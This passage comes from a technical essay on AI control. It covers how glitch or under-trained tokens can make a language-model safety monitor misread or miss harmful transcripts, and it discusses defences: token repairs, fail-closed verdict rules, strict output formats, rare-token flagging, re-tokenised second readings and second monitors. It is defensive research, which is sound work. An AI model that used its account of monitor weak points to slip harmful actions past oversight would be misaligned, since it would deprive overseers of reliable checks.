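GlitchCleaner also scored lower when another group tested it, this time on the same model. Fan and colleagues reported that it fixed 95.1% of glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, while Tang and colleagues measured 68.1%. Fan and colleagues trained the add-on on the listed tokens with the same prompts they had used to find them, so part of their score may reflect memorized answers to those prompts. GlitchPatch's 85.1% comes from the group that designed it and may also be lower when another group tests it.

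### What the repairs leave unsolved

GlitchPatch can't repair a token that has no other spelling. In the toy vocabulary, it can replace *ea* with e · a, but it has no replacement for a badly learned *e*. In Tang and colleagues' breakdown for Qwen3.8, 12.5% of the glitch tokens stayed broken.

| Why the token stayed broken | Share of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens |
|---|---|
| No usable alternative spelling | 5.0% |
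| No spelling scored high enough | 5.6% |
| The replacement failed the final test | 1.7% |
| The model failed all twelve prompts with the original token | 0.1% |
| The replacement failed the four confirmation prompts | 0.1% |

The fourth row has only about 30 tokens, but it may include some of the worst ones. If the model fails every prompt with the original token, m is zero and the score can't be calculated, so GlitchPatch keeps the original. An operator who cares about rare but severe failures should change this rule and test replacements for these tokens.

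GlitchPatch's list of replacements fits only one version of one model. After further training or a change to the vocabulary, the operator has to find the glitch tokens again and rebuild the list. Rebuilding took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 graphics processors. GlitchPatch also does nothing about tokens that the audit missed.

An operator who rents a monitor through a text-only interface can't use any of the four methods. GlitchPatch needs no access to the model's weights once the list is ready, but the provider would have to pass the replacement token numbers to the model.

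Nobody has measured whether these repairs improve a monitor's verdicts, and this is the most important gap in the research. GlitchPatch chooses replacements by how well the model repeats, spells and counts with them, and the best replacement for those tasks may not be the best for judging a transcript. GlitchPatch also made almost no difference to the model's answers about the text around a glitch token, so it may not change many verdicts either.

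An operator can check a repair by running the acceptance test from the previous section with and without it. The test should include the ordinary transcripts as well as those with anomalous strings, because a repair that changes the model itself could change verdicts that were already correct.

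## How a monitoring system should treat text it may not read correctly

An audit can miss tokens and a repair can fail, so a monitor will sometimes receive text it can't read properly. The result then depends on the surrounding system. The last two conditions are that this system treats a failed verdict as a pass and that no other check catches the failure. Ordinary software can detect a missing verdict and raise an alarm, but a wrong low score looks just like a correct one, so the system needs something to compare it with.

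### Failing closed

The main principle is fail-safe defaults, which means that a computer system should refuse access unless a rule explicitly permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that a mistake that keeps out someone who should have access gets fixed because that person complains, while a mistake that lets in someone who shouldn't have access may go unnoticed because everything seems to work.

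A monitoring system with the rule "alarm if s is greater than the threshold" does the opposite of what they recommend, because anything that isn't a high score passes. The fail-closed version is

pass only if s is a valid number from 0 to 100 and s ≤ τ

where τ is the alarm threshold. The two rules agree on every valid score. With a threshold of 50, they differ as follows.

| What the software receives | "Alarm if s > 50" | "Pass only if s is valid and s ≤ 50" |
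|---|---|---|
| 80 | Alarm | Alarm |
| 4, correctly | Pass | Pass |
| The special value "not a number" | Pass | Alarm |
| −1, used as an error code | Pass | Alarm |
| Nothing before the time limit | Depends on the code | Alarm |
| 4, for a transcript that deserves 80 | Pass | Pass |

Failing closed therefore removes condition 5 for missing verdicts and does nothing about wrong ones.

The system needs a time limit because a monitor stuck in a loop may never return an error. The operator can set the limit a little above the slowest normal cases in the acceptance test. If the monitor gives no verdict within the limit, an action that needs its approval waits, and a transcript it was checking afterwards should go to a reviewer.

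Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides whether the agent may take an action. *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, an independent blog post about the program's code, reports that auto mode blocks the action if the classifier's reply is unreadable or if the classifier returns an error or times out. It adds that users therefore have to go back to approving actions by hand whenever the classifier service is unstable. In other products, developers have to handle such failures themselves. Microsoft advises developers who use its content filter to check that the result doesn't contain an error, since an application that skips this check might treat unfiltered text as clean.

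### A strict verdict format

A system can fail closed only if its software recognises that a verdict is missing, and many programs for reading verdicts are built to find one even in unclear answers. The program in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, tries six kinds of pattern in turn. As a last resort, it takes whichever of "correct" and "incorrect" appears last in the answer. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but if a monitor broke off mid-explanation, just after writing that a file name is correct, the software would record a verdict that the monitor never gave. *Context Over Content* (2026) describes a program that sends any answer its rules can't interpret to another language model. It obtained a verdict in all 18,240 cases. A monitoring system that did the same could hide missing verdicts, which are its clearest sign of trouble.

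*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, has rules that suit a monitor better. It rejects answers longer than 10,000 characters and verdicts that are missing, ambiguous or conflicting, and it never infers a verdict from free text.

The choice of verdict words can also cause misreadings. In one test run described in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the software searched each answer for CORRECT before INCORRECT. Since the second word contains the first, it read every INCORRECT as CORRECT. The researchers noticed because a very small model appeared to have answered every trivia question correctly. SAFE and UNSAFE cause the same problem, and a monitor's operator might not notice it, because a long run of SAFE verdicts is normal for a healthy system. Choosing words that don't contain each other and requiring the whole line to match prevents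 this error.

Developers can also force the monitor to follow a format. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable when it wrote them as free text, but almost none were unreadable when the software enforced a format. A monitor that gets stuck repeating itself in its explanation could still reach the output limit before it gives a verdict.

Forcing a monitor to answer in a fixed format can turn a missing verdict into a wrong one. A monitor that can write only digits will write digits even if it can't read the text. The format should include an "unreadable" option, which the system should treat as an alarm. Before restricting the output, the software can also check how much probability the monitor gives to the allowed answers, as in *Unread or Unenforced?*.

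*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports that some judges returned correctly formatted answers with nothing in them, so the software has to check the contents as well as the format. A monitor that reads harmful text may also refuse to judge it. *JudgeSense* (2026) records refusals separately from malformed answers. A monitoring system should treat both as alarms but count them separately, because a refusal has a different cause and remedy.

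The number of extra alarms from failing closed depends on the monitor. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts any unreadable verdict as a failure and reports none in 72,620 judged outputs. By the rule of three, the true rate on similar text is probably below one in 24,000. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), three of four judges always gave a readable answer, but Gemini Flash returned a malformed one for at least one version of 55 of its 300 items. An operator with a monitor like that should fix its output format before failing closed, or there will be too many alarms to handle.

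### Floods of alarms

A serious objection to failing closed is that if every missing verdict sets off an alarm, a policy model that can prevent verdicts can also cause alarms at any time. Saltzer and Schroeder list "denial of use", which means stopping legitimate users from working, as one of three kinds of security violation. Too many alarms can also wear out the people who answer them.

There is some good evidence for the second problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Hyrax, a software company, describes a test by Anthropic in which people saw 1,053 dangerous commands and stopped only 143 (13.6%). The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands. People stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.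 So although failing closed makes condition 5 less likely to hold, many alarms could make condition 6 more likely to hold.

Failing closed still seems the better choice, because an operator can see a flood of alarms but may never learn about a harmful action that passed. The software also records the reason for each alarm, so it can group 500 missing verdicts from one session into a single case for a reviewer. The system can pause the session in the meantime, so the main loss is some delayed work.

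Before it involves a person, the system can try running the monitor again, which helps with network faults and random formatting errors. If such errors affect 1% of readings and are independent, the monitor would fail on about 10,000 of a million outputs the first time, and on only about 100 of those the second time. The system should log the first failure even if the second run succeeds, so that any pattern of failures remains visible.

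It can also return the output to the policy model and ask for a plain rewrite, for example with a shorter variable name or without a block of encoded data. An honest policy model loses a few seconds. For this to be safe:

- The system has to run the rewritten version, because the monitor's verdict doesn't apply to the original.
- It has to keep the original for reviewers.
- It has to limit the number of attempts.

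Tessl reports a similar arrangement in auto mode, where Claude is expected to change its approach after a block, and repeated blocks prompt the user. Some text can't be rewritten, such as the name of an existing file or a quotation in another language, and must go to a second reader. Telling the policy model which string caused the problem makes the rewrite easier but reveals one of the monitor's weak points. I would withhold the string at first and accept some failed rewrites.

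### Flagging rare tokens

The measures so far don't catch a wrong low score, because it arrives on time and in the right format. Checking the text before the monitor reads it can catch some of these. A small program encodes the finished prompt with the monitor's tokenizer, looks up each token number in the list from the audit, and flags any matches. This takes very little computing time. A flag means that the monitor may have misread something, and isn't evidence of misconduct.

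Anomalous tokens are common under a broad definition. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up 0.94% to 6.68% of all tokens in three large collections of chat data, depending on the model and the collection. At 1%, if the tokens were spread independently, a 200-token answer would have about an 87% chance of containing at least one, so a flag based on a list of all such tokens would be nearly useless. The list should contain only severely under-trained tokens and any others that changed a verdict in an acceptance test.

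False flags would also affect some users more than others. In GPT-4, about 82% of the glitch tokens that Li and colleagues found were symbols alone or symbols mixed with letters, as in program code. In Llama 2 7B, 46% contained characters outside the basic English set. Stricter lists have a similar bias. Land and Bartolo's examples from Llama 3 and Gemma include pieces of code, punctuation joined to line endings, and fragments of Korean and Hindi. If a flag meant a delay or a human review, programmers and people who write in less common languages would get worse service for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

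### A base-rate example with a million outputs

The numbers in this example are invented. A monitoring system reads 1,000,000 outputs. Ten of them are harmful and contain a string that makes the monitor return a low score. The flag catches nine of the ten. The chance that a flagged output is one of the harmful ones is

P(H | F) = P(F | H) P(H) / [P(F | H) P(H) + P(F | not H) P(not H)]

where H means that the output is one of the ten and F means that the program flags it. The result depends heavily on how many of the other outputs the program flags.

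| Share of other outputs flagged | False flags | True flags | Chance that a flagged output is one of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 9 | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,200 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9%, or 1 in 112 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47%, or about 1 in 2 |

Catching all ten instead of nine would hardly change the last column, because most of the flags are false. Axelsson (1999) made this point about software that detects break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could falsely flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be genuine. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would still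 respond to them.

A flag should therefore start another automatic check instead of calling a person. A further check can remove most false alarms. In Claude Code's auto mode, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while the full process wrongly flagged 0.4%, according to gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's figures.

### Reading the text again in different tokens

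For a flagged output, the obvious further check is to have the monitor read the same text in different tokens. In the toy vocabulary, the first reading of *eat* contains the under-trained token *ea*, and the second could be e · a · t. If the two scores differ a lot, the way the tokenizer split the text has probably affected the verdict. The safe rule is to use the higher score:

s = max(s₁, s₂)

and to treat the case as an alarm if either reading returns no verdict.

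This works only if the monitor can still read text in unusual tokens. The best evidence comes from the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who tried splitting the text into single characters as well as the random splits described earlier.

| Model | Performance kept, random splits | Performance kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
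| OLMo-2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models mostly did worse as the pieces got smaller, so a second reading should split the text no more than it has to.

These averages obscure a large drop in Llama's accuracy on BoolQ, one of the 20 benchmarks. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, which is fairly similar to asking a monitor for a verdict. With random splits, Llama's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 67.0%, while Qwen's fell from 84.8% to 79.8%, so Llama must have changed its answer to at least 19% of the questions. If a monitor like Llama reread a million outputs this way, the two readings would disagree on well over 100,000 of them, nearly always for harmless reasons.

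Zheng and colleagues also traced models' ability to cope to instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. Models that had only learned to predict text produced garbled continuations, and instruction tuning mostly fixed this. Even the tuned Llama model, though, seemed to treat the oddly split words as misspelled. It could repeat 92% of them correctly, but when asked which of two words was misspelled, it chose the real misspelling over the oddly split word only 56% of the time, little better than guessing. A monitor might take such text for careless or disguised writing and give it a higher score, which would cause false alarms.

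Code may be an exception. When Llama-3.1 had to choose the right description of a program from four options, its accuracy rose from 68.6% to 82.9% when the input was split into single characters. This result covers only one model and one task, but it is a reason to test single-character splitting on a monitor that mainly reads code.

Models have more trouble with unusual token splits in languages other than English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* covers 27 languages and six tasks. Llama 3.1 8B did worst, losing 23.8% of its performance when text was split at random and 41.0% when it was split into single characters. Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and 16.1%, and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9% and 20.9%. The losses tended to be worse in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. The second reading may therefore be least reliable for the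 people whose text is falsely flagged most often.

Ghosh and Jyothi, who ran that study, recommend training models on several splits of the same text. This training raised Qwen's accuracy with random splits from 71.8% to 74.8% on one benchmark. But accuracy with normal tokens also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss stayed at about 8.6%. The training seems to have made the model better at the task in general without making it much less sensitive to the splits.

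A better approach is to split only the listed tokens. The GlitchPatch repair does this, and it made almost no difference to answers about neighbouring text. The choice of pieces still matters. When Tang and colleagues split each glitch token into characters or bytes, three models could repeat, spell and measure only 32–36% of the tokens, or 48–54% with no limit on the number of pieces. With GlitchPatch's tested replacements, the same models managed 85–89%.

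In the invented example, suppose the two readings disagree on 1% of the harmless flagged outputs and on seven of the nine harmful ones. Reviewers would get seven real cases with either list, along with 10 false ones if the list flags 0.1% of outputs and 200 if it flags 2%. They could manage either number, although the second list needs about 20 times as many extra readings.

A second reading takes at least as much compute as the first. Splitting a whole transcript into single characters makes it three or four times longer in tokens, which may exceed the monitor's time limit or the amount of text it can accept. Using the higher of the two scores also produces more false alarms. If each reading alone would flag 5% of harmless outputs, the pair would flag between 5% and 10%. To stay at 5%, the developer has to raise the threshold, and the monitor will then miss some attacks. An operator who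 can send the monitor only text can't control how that text is split into tokens.

### A differently built second monitor

The operator could instead give the text to another model with a different tokenizer. This works through a text-only interface and can also catch mistakes unrelated to tokens. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend a similar arrangement, which they call separation of privilege. For example, if a lock needs two keys held by different people, no single accident or deception can open it.

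The benefit of a second monitor depends on how often both monitors fail on the same text. If each fails on one output in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one in a million. If a third of the outputs on which one monitor fails also cause the other to fail, both fail on one in 3,000.

Related models share many weak tokens. For example, Li and colleagues found a 42% overlap between Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B, which use the same tokenizer. Models with different tokenizers should overlap less, since text that is one under-trained token for one model may be split into several familiar tokens for the other. Both could still struggle with the same rare language or badly garbled text.

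With a second monitor, the operator has to run and test another model. The operator also has to measure how often at least one of the two monitors raises a false alarm, because that can't be worked out from their separate false alarm rates alone.

### Whether weaker monitors are more exposed

In trusted monitoring, the monitor is usually the weaker model, so it matters whether weaker models have more anomalous tokens. The fairest comparisons are between models of different sizes that share a tokenizer. The first two rows below give the share of the vocabulary that failed Tang and colleagues' broad test in 2026. The other rows give the number of tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed as under-trained in 2024. They tested nearly the same number of tokens for both models in each pair.

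| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 17.2% | 70B: 12.4% |
| Gemma 4 | E4B: 18.4% | 31B: 13.8% |
| Gemma | 2B: 3,161 | 7B: 800 |
| Llama 3 | 8B: 556 | 70B: 462 |
| Command R | 35B: 306 | 104B: 75 |
| Llama 2 | 7B: 20 | 70B: 32 |
| GPT-2 | Medium: 49 | XL: 67 |

The larger model did better in five of the seven pairs, sometimes by a lot. But the smaller model did better in the Llama 2 and GPT-2 pairs, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The comparisons weren't controlled, and the models in a pair may have had different training data. The broad test also includes spelling and counting, which larger models may be better at. The strict test measures how likely a model is to write a token, and a larger model might learn more thoroughly never to write one it hasn't seen. That could explain the two exceptions, but it is only a guess.

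Weaker monitors are probably somewhat more exposed. Their main disadvantage may be that they are worse at reading the same text in different tokens. The difference in token counts matters less, because every model in the table has some anomalous tokens and condition 1 needs only one. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the models with the best normal scores also kept the most of their performance. Ghosh and Jyothi found a smaller effect within one family: on a multilingual question-answering task with random splits, Qwen3 4B lost 14.6% of its performance and Qwen3 14B lost 10.8%. None of these comparisons measured whether anomalous tokens change a small monitor's verdicts more often than a large one's.

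A "trusted" monitor is one that developers believe won't deliberately help the policy model. The term can be misleading, because such a monitor can still misread what the policy model writes and return the wrong score. Developers therefore also need evidence that the monitor reads transcripts correctly.

An operator who runs a small trusted model on its own computers can audit the whole vocabulary, look up every token number, repair individual tokens and control how the software splits the text for a second reading. The operator can do much less with a stronger monitor rented through a text-only interface. This control may well matter more than the few percentage points by which a larger model's vocabulary is cleaner.

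A stronger model can help as a second monitor even if the operator doesn't trust it. If an output passes only when both monitors give it a low score, the untrusted model can add alarms but can't cancel one from the trusted monitor. At worst, it misses what the trusted monitor also misses or wastes reviewers' time with false alarms. The operator can measure much of that wasted time beforehand by running the model on harmless transcripts.
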